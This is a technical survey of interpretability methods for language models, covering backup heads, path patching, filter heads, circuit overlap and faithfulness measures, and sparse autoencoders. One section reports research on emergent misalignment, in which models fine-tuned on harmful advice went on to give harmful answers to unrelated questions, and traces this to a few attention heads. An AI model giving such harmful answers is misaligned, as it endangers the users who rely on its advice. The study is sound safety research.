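In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers. The correct name's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by another 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

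To find backups for the main heads, Gong and colleagues ablated each of the other heads twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, and ranked them by how much the effect of ablation grew. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUC-ROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups (AUC-ROC 0.40), so the result depends on which heads are removed.

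Ahmad and colleagues doubt that the backups are dormant. In four models that judged statements true or false, they varied the signal in one or two key neurons and measured the contribution $E$ of later components to the answer. Within the normal range, this was roughly a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

Of the 81 later components the signal could reach, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope contributes less to the correct answer when the signal is strong and more when it is weak, so it looks like a backup that switches on when someone removes the signal. Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 Small followed the same pattern. Gong and colleagues' figures fit this account fairly well, since their backups already contributed 0.57 before the removal.

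On either account, compensation can distort a comparison between families. If a backup head compensates for head 1 on dates but not on heights, head 1 will seem to matter only for heights. Researchers can check for this by repeating the ablation with the later heads' outputs fixed at their values from the run without ablation.

### Finding the readers

An attention head can use an activation's component along a direction in three ways. The component can affect the head's query, which determines which positions the head attends to. It can affect the key at a position, which determines how much attention that position receives. It can also affect the value vector, which determines what the head copies from a position.

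Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, tests these routes one at a time. To measure how a sender head influences a reader's query, researchers:

1. run the base and source prompts and save the output of every head;
2. run the base prompt again with the sender's output from the source run, hold the other heads at their base outputs, and record the reader's query;
3. run the base prompt a third time, insert only the recorded query, and measure the change in the answer.

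To test a direction instead of a whole head, they can change only the projection onto $d$ in the second step.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first identified the name movers as the heads with the largest positive direct effect on the correct name's lead. They then patched the paths into the name movers' queries, which led them to the heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues describe this signal as mostly keeping the name movers from attending to the repeated name's position.

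A simpler check separates effects on attention from effects on copying. Researchers save the attention patterns from the base run, then patch along the direction while holding those patterns fixed. Suppose a reader head attends to two positions, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and copies +2 from the first and −2 from the second. Its output is 1.6. If the patch reverses the weights, the output becomes −1.6. With the patterns frozen, the output stays at 1.6, so the effect disappears. If the patch had instead changed what the head copies, the effect would remain. Two families might depend on the same reader head but give different results on this test, which would show that the head does a different job in each.

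Path patching also has limitations. Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks between two heads respond to the change, so an apparently direct connection may include the effect of an MLP block. They studied only attention heads. The model could still do the task when any single MLP block after the first layer was removed, but it failed when all of them were removed, so their circuit leaves out something the task requires. Holding the other heads fixed also excludes any influence that passes through them. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures the total effect of one head on another.

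Even a convincing account of which heads write and read a direction can omit a lot. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) tested the standard explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text, for example by predicting "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". In that explanation, an earlier head records at "athan" that the previous token was "N". The induction head then attends to the position with that record and copies the token there.

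One experiment tested the standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. It kept the paths into the induction heads that the explanation includes and replaced the inputs to all other paths with unrelated text. The standard paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's predictions. Adding routes through other first-layer heads at the relevant tokens raised this to 48.6%. The standard paths do contribute, but most of the effect in this small model depends on other paths.

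### Filter heads

Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, give one of the most detailed accounts of heads that do the same job for many kinds of question. In a typical prompt, they listed a peach and four objects, such as a bus and a pen, then asked Llama-3.3-70B to pick out the fruit. At the final token, certain heads in the middle layers attended mainly to the peach.

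The researchers tested whether these heads' queries contain the criterion "is a fruit" by saving the queries from this prompt and inserting them into a prompt with a different list and question, such as finding the vehicle. If the queries contain the criterion, the model should now choose the fruit in the new list.

Patching one head was usually too weak to change the answer, partly because other heads counteracted its effect. The researchers therefore trained a mask that selects which of the model's heads to patch. The training objective rewarded a high score for the intended item and low scores for the rest of the list, and it penalized each additional patched head. The resulting mask selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total.

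They call the share of cases in which the patched model prefers the intended item the causality score. They found the heads using object categories and then tested the same heads on other criteria:

| Criterion | Example | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Object type | Find the fruit | 0.863 |
| Profession | Who is an actor? | 0.836 |
| Landmark's country | Which is in Peru? | 0.576 |
| Nationality | Who is from China? | 0.504 |
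| Rhyme | Which rhymes with "glue"? | 0.041 |

The scores include only questions the model answered correctly without intervention, so it must solve the rhymes in some other way, even though the prompts have the same form. For nationality and landmarks, the scores rose to 0.625 and 0.670 when the prompt first told the model to recall the relevant facts. This suggests the heads work best when the items' representations already contain the necessary information.

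Several controls support the claim that the queries carry a criterion. The score was still 0.80 when no item in the source list fitted the question, so the queries were not just carrying the source prompt's answer. When the researchers also swapped the keys of two items in the new list, the model chose the other item in 78% of cases, so the queries specify what to look for and the keys describe the items. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model look for either one, with a score of 0.65.

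The criterion also carried over between languages and list formats. Sharma and colleagues repeated the main experiments in Gemma-2-27B, where scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.85 within and between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. Scores were about 0.8 between single-line and bulleted lists.

Transfer between tasks was more uneven. In Llama, heads found on one selection task generally worked on other selection tasks, such as choosing the first or last item of a given type. They failed on counting, although heads found on counting worked to some extent on selection. Heads found on questions like "Do you see a kitchen appliance in the list?" had little effect even on those questions.

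Ablation gave similar results. The researchers prevented the heads at the final token from attending to anything except the start of the text. On basic selection questions the model had answered correctly, this reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while ablating the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%. Ablating the heads found on each of the other tasks left accuracy at 89.8% on counting and 98.6% on checking whether an item was present.

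Then the researchers put the question before the list. The model's accuracy was 99.3% in both orders, but the causality scores dropped to almost zero. They suspected that, with the question first, the model checks each item as it reads it and marks the ones that match, so at the end it only has to find the mark.

To test this, they replaced each item's representations with those of the same word in neutral text, which should erase any mark. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first, but only to 96.1% when it came last. They also took each item's representations from a prompt with a different question, arranged so that exactly one item carried a mark. They then patched in the final tokens' representations from yet another prompt. The model consistently chose the marked item when the question came first and the final-token patch was in an early or middle layer, even though that item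 fitted neither question in the two main prompts.

The model therefore has two mechanisms for the same task, and the order of the prompt largely determines which one it uses. The two can also operate together, since queries from prompts with the question first still scored 0.398 when the researchers inserted them into prompts with the question last. Testing only one order would have missed the second mechanism, and pooling both orders would have produced a moderate average score that describes neither mechanism.

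### Lexical task heads

The evidence that filter heads have a shared role comes from moving their queries between prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* instead examines what heads write, multiplying each head's output by the model's final matrix to get scores for words. A head counts as a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of prompts of a given style, at least one of its ten highest-scoring words describes the task. For antonyms, these words are typically "opposite" and "reverse".

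On average, 73% of these heads were common to prompts with instructions and prompts with examples. The researchers did not rely on this overlap alone, because the same head can write different information in different tasks. For example, head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B writes words like "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when the task is to name a product's manufacturer. A comparison of those two tasks based only on overlap would count it as a shared head.

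The researchers therefore tested whether the heads' outputs are interchangeable. They averaged these outputs over prompts such as "The capital city of Japan is" and, separately, over prompts containing examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They inserted a scaled version of each average into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which the model had completed incorrectly. The two averages improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from related tasks, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though those tasks shared some of the heads.

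The heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task, so for some tasks they are evidently only a small part of the mechanism. The method also favours tasks with an obvious name, since it would miss a head that represents a task without writing a recognisable word for it.

### Comparing heads across three models

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, followed most of this procedure but compared models instead of input families. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Each copy then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment.

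In each copy, they found a direction that separates harmful from acceptable answers. They then inserted each head's output from the fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far this moved the state at layer 23 towards the direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Replacing each copy's top five with their counterparts from the original model reduced the share of harmful answers:

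| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between copies. On average, the substitutes restored 59% to 119% of the effect that a copy's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers, so the outputs are at least partly interchangeable. However, the tests used only nine prompts, and all three copies started from the same weights, which makes them more likely to change the same heads.

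The top five heads also leave much of the change unexplained. Based on the average scores that Haseeb and Tahir report, inserting all five into the original model produces about 22% of the total shift towards the direction for the medical copy and about half for the other two copies. The rest must come from other heads, MLP blocks or interactions between them. Fine-tuning also changed the MLP blocks, but the ranking covered only heads.

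If researchers found that the same heads write and read the direction for dates and heights, they could rule out models B and C, which they could not do from transfer alone. But head 1 might still only pass on results from separate earlier components, in which case the families would share the last steps of a mechanism but not the comparison itself. To find out, researchers would have to trace head 1's queries, keys and values back towards the input in each family. They would also have to test whether the components they found can produce the answers without the rest of the model.

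## Comparing circuits between families

A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. Researchers can compare a circuit for dates with one for heights by testing how many parts they share, whether each matters more to its own family than to the other, and whether one can perform the other's task. These three comparisons often give different results.

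### Names and coloured objects in GPT-2

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick made an early case that models reuse circuits. In GPT-2 Medium, they compared the John-and-Mary task with a task whose prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then asks for the colour of one of them.

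Path patching showed that the two circuits begin and end alike but differ in the middle. In both, early heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and late "mover" heads, like the name movers in GPT-2 Small, supply the answer. For names, three inhibition heads make the movers ignore one name, and a "negative mover" head lowers that name's score. For colours, three other heads direct the movers to the object the question is about. Together the circuits contain 32 heads, and 25 (78%) belong to both. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two.

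GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on this task too, but they attended to all the colours instead of just the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. The movers also attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the answer roughly tripled.

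The repair is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because two tasks can share heads that do a different job in each. If the movers respond to inhibition heads on colours as they do on names, then a particular change in the inhibition heads should cause a particular change in the movers. The repair tested this prediction, and the movers changed as expected.

Some of the improvement supports this conclusion better than the rest. The negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers would probably help on many tasks. The inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. This is better evidence because their direct effect on the output is too small to explain the gain, so much of it must come through the movers. However, the intervention had to specify which colours were wrong. Without that information, the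 inhibition heads slightly harmed performance. The connection between inhibition heads and movers therefore works on colours, but the model doesn't use it well there without intervention.

### Three ways to compare circuits

Path patching is laborious, so most recent studies find circuits automatically. They treat the model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can receive its output, so GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges.

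Patching every edge separately would take too long. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a faster approximation, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It starts from a pair of prompts with different answers. It scores each edge by multiplying the difference in the sending node's output between the prompts by the answer's gradient at the receiving node. A single gradient can be zero even where a larger change would matter, so the method averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest scores, often between 1% and 5% of the total.

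Suppose this produces a date circuit and a height circuit with ten components each, of which six are the same. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{6}{14} \approx 0.43$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. The 78% overlap in GPT-2 is also a Jaccard index, since 32 is the number of heads that appear in at least one of the two circuits.

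In cross-ablation, researchers remove each circuit in turn and measure how much accuracy falls on one family. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) summarises the result as a specificity gap, which is the accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit minus the average lost by removing other tasks' circuits. Suppose accuracy on dates falls by 40 points without the date circuit, 35 without the height circuit and 10 without a circuit for naming capital cities. The average for the other two circuits is 22.5 points, so the gap is 40 − 22.5 = 17.5 points.

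The separate figures are more useful than the gap for judging whether a mechanism is shared. Removing the height circuit lowers performance on dates almost as much as removing the date circuit does, and removing the unrelated capital-city circuit lowers it much less. If removing the capital-city circuit had also lowered it by 35 points, the result for heights would not be evidence of a shared way of comparing things.

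Cross-faithfulness tests whether one family's circuit is enough for the other. Researchers run a date question, keep only the edges in the height circuit, and give all other edges the values they have on a paired date question with the opposite answer. They then calculate

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{paired}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{paired}}}$$

where $m$ is the lead of "yes" over "no" in each run. If the lead is 3 in the full model, −3 on the paired question and 1.5 with only the height circuit intact, then $F = 4.5/6 = 0.75$. The height circuit determines only which edges to keep. Both runs use date questions, so no activations move between families. A high score shows that the same connections are enough in both, but the connections might carry different information.

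Even the date circuit may not fully reproduce the model's behaviour on dates. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano therefore divide a circuit's score on another task by the score of that task's own circuit (*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, 2026). They warn that small denominators can inflate the result. For example, if the height circuit scores 0.10 on dates and the date circuit scores 0.12, the ratio is 0.83, although neither circuit reproduces much of the behaviour.

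Overlap between circuits is a poor measure of their faithfulness. In GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from EAP-IG were more faithful than circuits from an earlier method, even though both shared many nodes with circuits found by direct intervention.

### How much overlap to expect

Random sets of heads are too easy a baseline, because some components matter to almost any task. Li and Subramani measured this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, the John-and-Mary task and school science questions. For each task, they kept the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

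With EAP-IG, the specificity gap was 0.7 percentage points, so removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own circuit. Circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. A date circuit and a height circuit with a Jaccard index of 0.56 would be no more alike than the average pair of circuits for different tasks in this study.

Much of the overlap is in MLP blocks, which made up 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. The other three were attention heads. One attended mostly to the start of the text, and two attended to relevant words in every task. The gap can also be small, whatever the circuits contain, if removing either circuit leaves the model close to guessing, because accuracy then has little room to fall further.

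The method can find task-specific components where they exist. When Li and Subramani removed the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to the circuit it was paired with, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing such components harmed other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit they came from.

The choice of method affected overlap more than the choice of task. A second method, relevance patching, gave a specificity gap of 5.4 points. When relevance patching and EAP-IG were applied to the same task, their circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. If researchers used one method for dates and the other for heights, the overlap between the two circuits would largely reflect the methods.

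Li and Subramani argue that earlier work on reuse, including the GPT-2 study, did not separate a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. I think this criticism applies less to the GPT-2 study than to an overlap figure alone. The study compared only attention heads, so MLP blocks could not inflate its 78% overlap, and it identified what the heads do. It also noted that in GPT-2 Small, the known circuit for completing a range of years shares practically no heads with the names circuit. That is only one comparison, and in a smaller model, so a measured baseline from several unrelated tasks would still have been useful.

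The unit of comparison also matters. The same models seem to share most of their components between tasks when one counts whole blocks, but almost none when one counts individual MLP neurons. When Li and Subramani built circuits from neurons, the specificity gaps rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points for the two methods, and the overlap between tasks was near zero, except between two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. But the neuron circuits varied so much from prompt to prompt that the neurons common to at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit.

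Counting shared edges also gives lower overlap than counting shared nodes, because two tasks can use the same components but connect them differently. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports this difference for every pair of tasks it compared in Gemma-3-12B.

### Two circuits for one task

Low overlap is just as hard to interpret. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a circuit for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for choosing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit still gave the correct name a higher score than the other name in every test sentence.

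Finding different circuits for dates and heights therefore does not show that the model handles them differently. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that a task has many valid circuits, none of which is *the* mechanism.

One of their own results complicates that conclusion. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. Yet 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are disproportionately important, or a circuit that works in isolation can fail when the rest of the model is active. In the second case, success in isolation would be weak evidence that the model normally uses that circuit to compute its answer.

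Researchers should search for a date circuit more than once, with different prompts and random seeds, before interpreting a low overlap between date and height circuits. The overlap between two date circuits shows how much agreement to expect from the method when the family is the same.

### Arithmetic and grammar

Kisako and colleagues applied both overlap and cross-faithfulness to ten tasks in five models. The circuits for calculating in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three") were similar. The circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling out the same expression in words were quite different. The circuits therefore depended more on what the model had to do than on the form of the input.

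Two tasks also tested for a shared ability to work out structure. In one, the model had to identify which part of an expression like "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it had to answer a comparable question about the grammatical structure of a short sentence. The circuit for each task did poorly on the other. More generally, circuits for arithmetic transferred poorly to grammatical tasks and vice versa.

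*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found weaker contrasts over a broader range of tasks. It compared "formal" tasks, which test knowledge of the language itself, with "functional" tasks, which use language for another purpose. The median cross-faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. Between the groups, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. Circuits transferred slightly better within a group, but even there a typical circuit reproduced little of the model's behaviour on another task.

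In that study, the circuits that worked best on other tasks were large, although some large circuits transferred poorly. Kisako and colleagues saw a related problem in Llama-3.1-8B. When every circuit contained 2.5% of the edges, the spelling circuit could also do arithmetic reasonably well. They repeated the analysis in Qwen3-8B with the smallest circuits that reproduced 85% of their own task, and the spelling circuits transferred less. At the fixed size, the spelling circuits had probably included edges that spelling doesn't need.

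Some circuits transferred fairly well despite having little overlap. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few edges may account for much of the performance on several tasks, whereas the Jaccard index counts every edge equally.

### One circuit, two mechanisms

A circuit that is faithful to two families may still contain a separate mechanism for each. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing tasks on purpose. One task was addition. The other, entity binding, asks which object is in a given box after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". They found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each task alone and for an equal mixture, keeping the top 5% of edges each time. Faithfulness was as follows:

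| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits fail on each other's task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of its edges, 28% belong to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit and 2% to neither. The search mostly combined parts of the two circuits. Finding one faithful circuit for pooled date and height questions therefore doesn't show that the families share a mechanism.

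These percentages also show that a circuit can contain many unnecessary edges. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit has only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it is just as faithful on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges were evidently unnecessary, and any overlap figure for that circuit would have counted them too.

Rai and colleagues then asked whether a single task might also hide several mechanisms. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Across three models, the 136 pairs of variants gave these results:

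| Transfer between the two variants | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Works both ways | 43 | 0.54 |
| Works one way only | 86 | 0.55 |
| Fails both ways | 7 | 0.45 |

Most pairs transferred in only one direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. One-way transfer can mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and more, or that two different mechanisms partly overlap. The Jaccard index was almost the same for pairs that transferred both ways and pairs that transferred one way, so it could not have replaced the transfer test.

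As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. They score every edge on each prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per group. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the grouping largely separated the two variants without using their labels. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The method can therefore reveal a sharp division in a pooled set of dates and heights, but may miss a subtler one.

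### A common core with local variation

In many cases, two families probably share only some of their components. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, by Zheng and Shi, tries to measure the shared and unshared components separately for contextual entrainment, the reuse of material from the prompt. For example, in the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence makes "Tokyo" a more likely continuation and can reduce the lead of the correct answer, "Beijing".

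Zheng and Shi studied 19 relations, such as country and capital or object and colour, in four broad families. In Llama-3.1-8B, they searched for sets of 80 heads whose removal makes the distracting word affect the model's answer less. They measured success as recovery, the increase in the correct answer's lead divided by the decrease the distracting sentence had caused. If the sentence reduces the lead from 4 to 2 and removing the heads raises it to 3.5, recovery is 0.75.

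| How they chose the heads | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Search on all relations together ("global") | 1.464 |
| Search on the one relation tested | 1.404 |
| Search on the relation's family | 1.306 |
| Family search, excluding the global heads | 0.959 |
| Heads that searches on single relations rarely found | 0.082 |

Values above 1 mean that the intervention overshoots. In the example, a recovery of 1.5 would raise the lead to 5, higher than it was before the distracting sentence. Recovery therefore measures the strength of an intervention, not its share of a mechanism, so subtracting 0.959 from 1.306 does not show that the global heads account for 0.347 of the effect. Recovery also depends on the number of heads. The global set scored 0.724 with 40 heads and 1.464 with 80.

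The overlap supports a common core of heads. On average, the global set shared 40.25 heads with a family set and 32.84 with a single-relation set, compared with 6.25 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 global heads appeared in at least one single-relation set. This is weaker evidence, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of the global heads.

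After adjusting for how easy each relation was to repair, heads from another relation in the same family still gave slightly more recovery than heads from a different family. Recovery was 0.512 above average with heads from the same relation, 0.069 above with heads from another relation in the same family, and 0.054 below with heads from a different family.

The results for the family sets without global heads are harder to interpret. These sets had lower recovery, which Zheng and Shi take as evidence that much of the family effect comes from the core. But excluding the global heads also replaced about half of each set with lower-ranked heads, which would weaken most sets. Recovery was also still nearly full, at 0.959. Removing heads outside the core can therefore counteract most of the distraction, so the core is not the only good place to intervene.

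### Verb agreement in 29 languages

Any cut-off for circuit membership is somewhat arbitrary. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, avoid using one by comparing the importance of every head. They asked models from five families to conjugate verbs in 29 languages, using prompts that name a verb and end with a pronoun. They then patched each head's output from a prompt with one pronoun, such as "she", into a prompt with another, such as "I", and measured how far this restored the first prompt's verb form. This produced a map of head importance for each language, and they correlated the maps within each model.

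The maps were similar among the 24 languages that change the verb to match the subject. They were less similar between those languages and the four, including Chinese, that do not change it in the forms tested. The prompts had the same structure in every language, so the prompt format alone cannot explain the difference.

English is a useful control because it changes the verb only in the third person singular ("she speaks"). In those sentences, its map resembled the maps of the 24 languages more closely than it did in sentences where the verb stays the same. Both sets of sentences are in English, so differences in script or in the amount of training text cannot explain this difference. The same kind of control would help with dates and heights, if researchers can find questions in one family that mention two dates but require no comparison.

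Similarity was also higher when Gidi and colleagues measured the contrast between two verb forms ("speaks" against "speak") rather than the score of the correct form alone. The contrast excludes influences that raise or lower both scores equally. The higher similarity therefore suggests that the languages share more of the computation for choosing the ending than of the rest of the prediction.

In the main analysis behind the maps, Gidi and colleagues ignored the sign of each effect, so a head that promotes the right form in one language and suppresses it in another counts as similar. They also checked whether heads important in two languages attend to the same things, and found an average similarity of about 0.93. This is weak evidence that the heads do the same job, because the researchers divided attention into only three categories (the pronoun, the verb and everything else), and heads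 in both groups of languages attend mostly to the third. Even the average profiles of the two groups, which they describe as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

### Reporting partial sharing

An overlap percentage is hard to interpret unless readers know the method, the size of the circuits and whether it counts heads, neurons or edges. They also need at least two figures for comparison: the overlap with an unrelated family, and the overlap between repeated searches on the same family. Attention heads and MLP blocks should have separate figures, because including MLP blocks can make almost any two circuits look alike.

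Faithfulness needs a figure for each direction, along with each family's score for its own circuit. Suppose researchers obtain these results from circuits of equal size:

| Circuit found on | Tested on dates | Tested on heights |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Heights | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Capital cities | 0.10 | 0.15 |

They could then report:

The connections in the date circuit are enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on heights, but those in an unrelated circuit of the same size are not. The height circuit reproduces only about a third of the behaviour on dates.

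This is more informative than an average of the two directions, but it does not show that dates and heights share a mechanism. The date circuit could work on heights because it contains a separate mechanism for them, as the mixed circuit did for addition and entity binding. To check, researchers can keep only the edges that the two circuits share. If those edges reproduce both behaviours, that is good evidence for a shared mechanism. If they reproduce neither, the shared edges depend on parts of the circuits that differ between the families, such as separate comparisons that feed the same late heads.

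Researchers can then test the common part as the GPT-2 study did, by using what they know about it in one family to predict the effect of an intervention in the other. For example, if changing an early head makes a later head favour the earlier date, the same change on height questions should have a corresponding effect on the later head.

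## Using feature dictionaries to compare families

Attention heads and MLP blocks are coarse units for comparing families. A head that belongs to both the date circuit and the height circuit may write different information in each, like the Llama head that writes words for cities in one task and for companies in another. Several things can also change at once along a single direction. Researchers therefore learn a dictionary of smaller parts, called features, and use it to break down what a direction or a head carries in each family.

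### Sparse autoencoders

Language models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large set of directions and describes each activation with only a few of them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this description as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \epsilon(x)$$

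where $x$ is the activation, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation, which is zero for most features and never negative. The vector $b$ is the same for every input. The reconstruction error $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary fails to capture.

In the simplest version, each feature also has an encoder vector $e_i$ and a constant $c_i$, and its activation is $\max(0,\ e_i \cdot x + c_i)$. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

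$$\|\epsilon(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared error rewards an accurate description, the sum rewards one that uses few features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Some SAEs, such as TopK SAEs, enforce sparsity directly by keeping the $k$ highest feature scores and setting the rest to zero. Researchers name the features after training, usually by looking at the texts that activate them.

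*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair of vectors, although a feature is often identified with $v_i$ alone. The encoder vector determines which states activate the feature, and $v_i$ determines what the feature adds to the state. Two features can therefore respond to different inputs and still write along almost the same direction, as heads 1 and 2 do in model B.

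### Breaking down a direction

Take a pair of prompts with opposite answers, and let $\Delta f_i$ be the change in a feature's activation between them. The SAE equation then splits the change along a direction $d$ into one term per feature and one for the error:

$$d \cdot \Delta = \sum_i \Delta f_i\,(d \cdot v_i) + d \cdot \Delta\epsilon$$

Suppose this gives the following results for dates and heights:

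| Feature | $d \cdot v_i$ | $\Delta f_i$, dates | Contribution, dates | $\Delta f_i$, heights | Contribution, heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First date is earlier" | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "First person is taller" | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| "The answer is yes" | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.8 | | 0.8 |
| Sum | | | 4.0 | | 4.0 |

As in the earlier example with heads, the total change is the same in both families, but they share only the feature for the answer, which supplies 30% of the change. Another 20% is in the error, where the dictionary can't show whether the families share anything.

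Running $d$ itself through the encoder can give misleading results, because the encoder was made for complete activations and $d$ may involve a decrease in some feature. An SAE cannot express a decrease because its feature activations are never negative.

An SAE trained on attention outputs can break down what attention heads write in the same way. One head's output might include both "the first date is earlier" and "the question is about dates", but only the former is relevant to the answer.

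### Ranking features by their effect

A feature can contribute a lot to the change along $d$ without affecting the answer. Marks and colleagues therefore rank features by their indirect effect, which is how much the answer's lead changes when they patch one feature's activation from the source prompt into the base prompt. They approximate this effect with gradients, much as EAP-IG does for edges.

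A study outside language shows that a feature can be active without affecting a particular output. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, trained SAEs on a transformer that processes signals from a neutrino detector. They found features for physical properties such as the brightness of an event. Removing these features left the model's estimate of the neutrino's direction essentially unchanged. But when they trained a second output module on the same activations to predict the size of the error in that estimate, its output did depend on features for brightness and signal quality.

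For dates and heights, a full comparison would go as follows:

1. Use one dictionary for both families, and check that its reconstruction error is similar in each.
2. Break down the change along the direction in each family.
3. Rank the features in each family by their effect on the answer.
4. Compare the highest-ranked features, with an unrelated family as a baseline.
5. On new prompts, patch only the shared features, then only the family-specific ones.

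In the example above, patching the "the answer is yes" feature might flip the answer in both families. Researchers would still need to reverse the question, as described earlier, to learn whether dates and heights share anything besides the answer. If patching the family-specific features also flips the answers, the model probably compares dates and heights separately.

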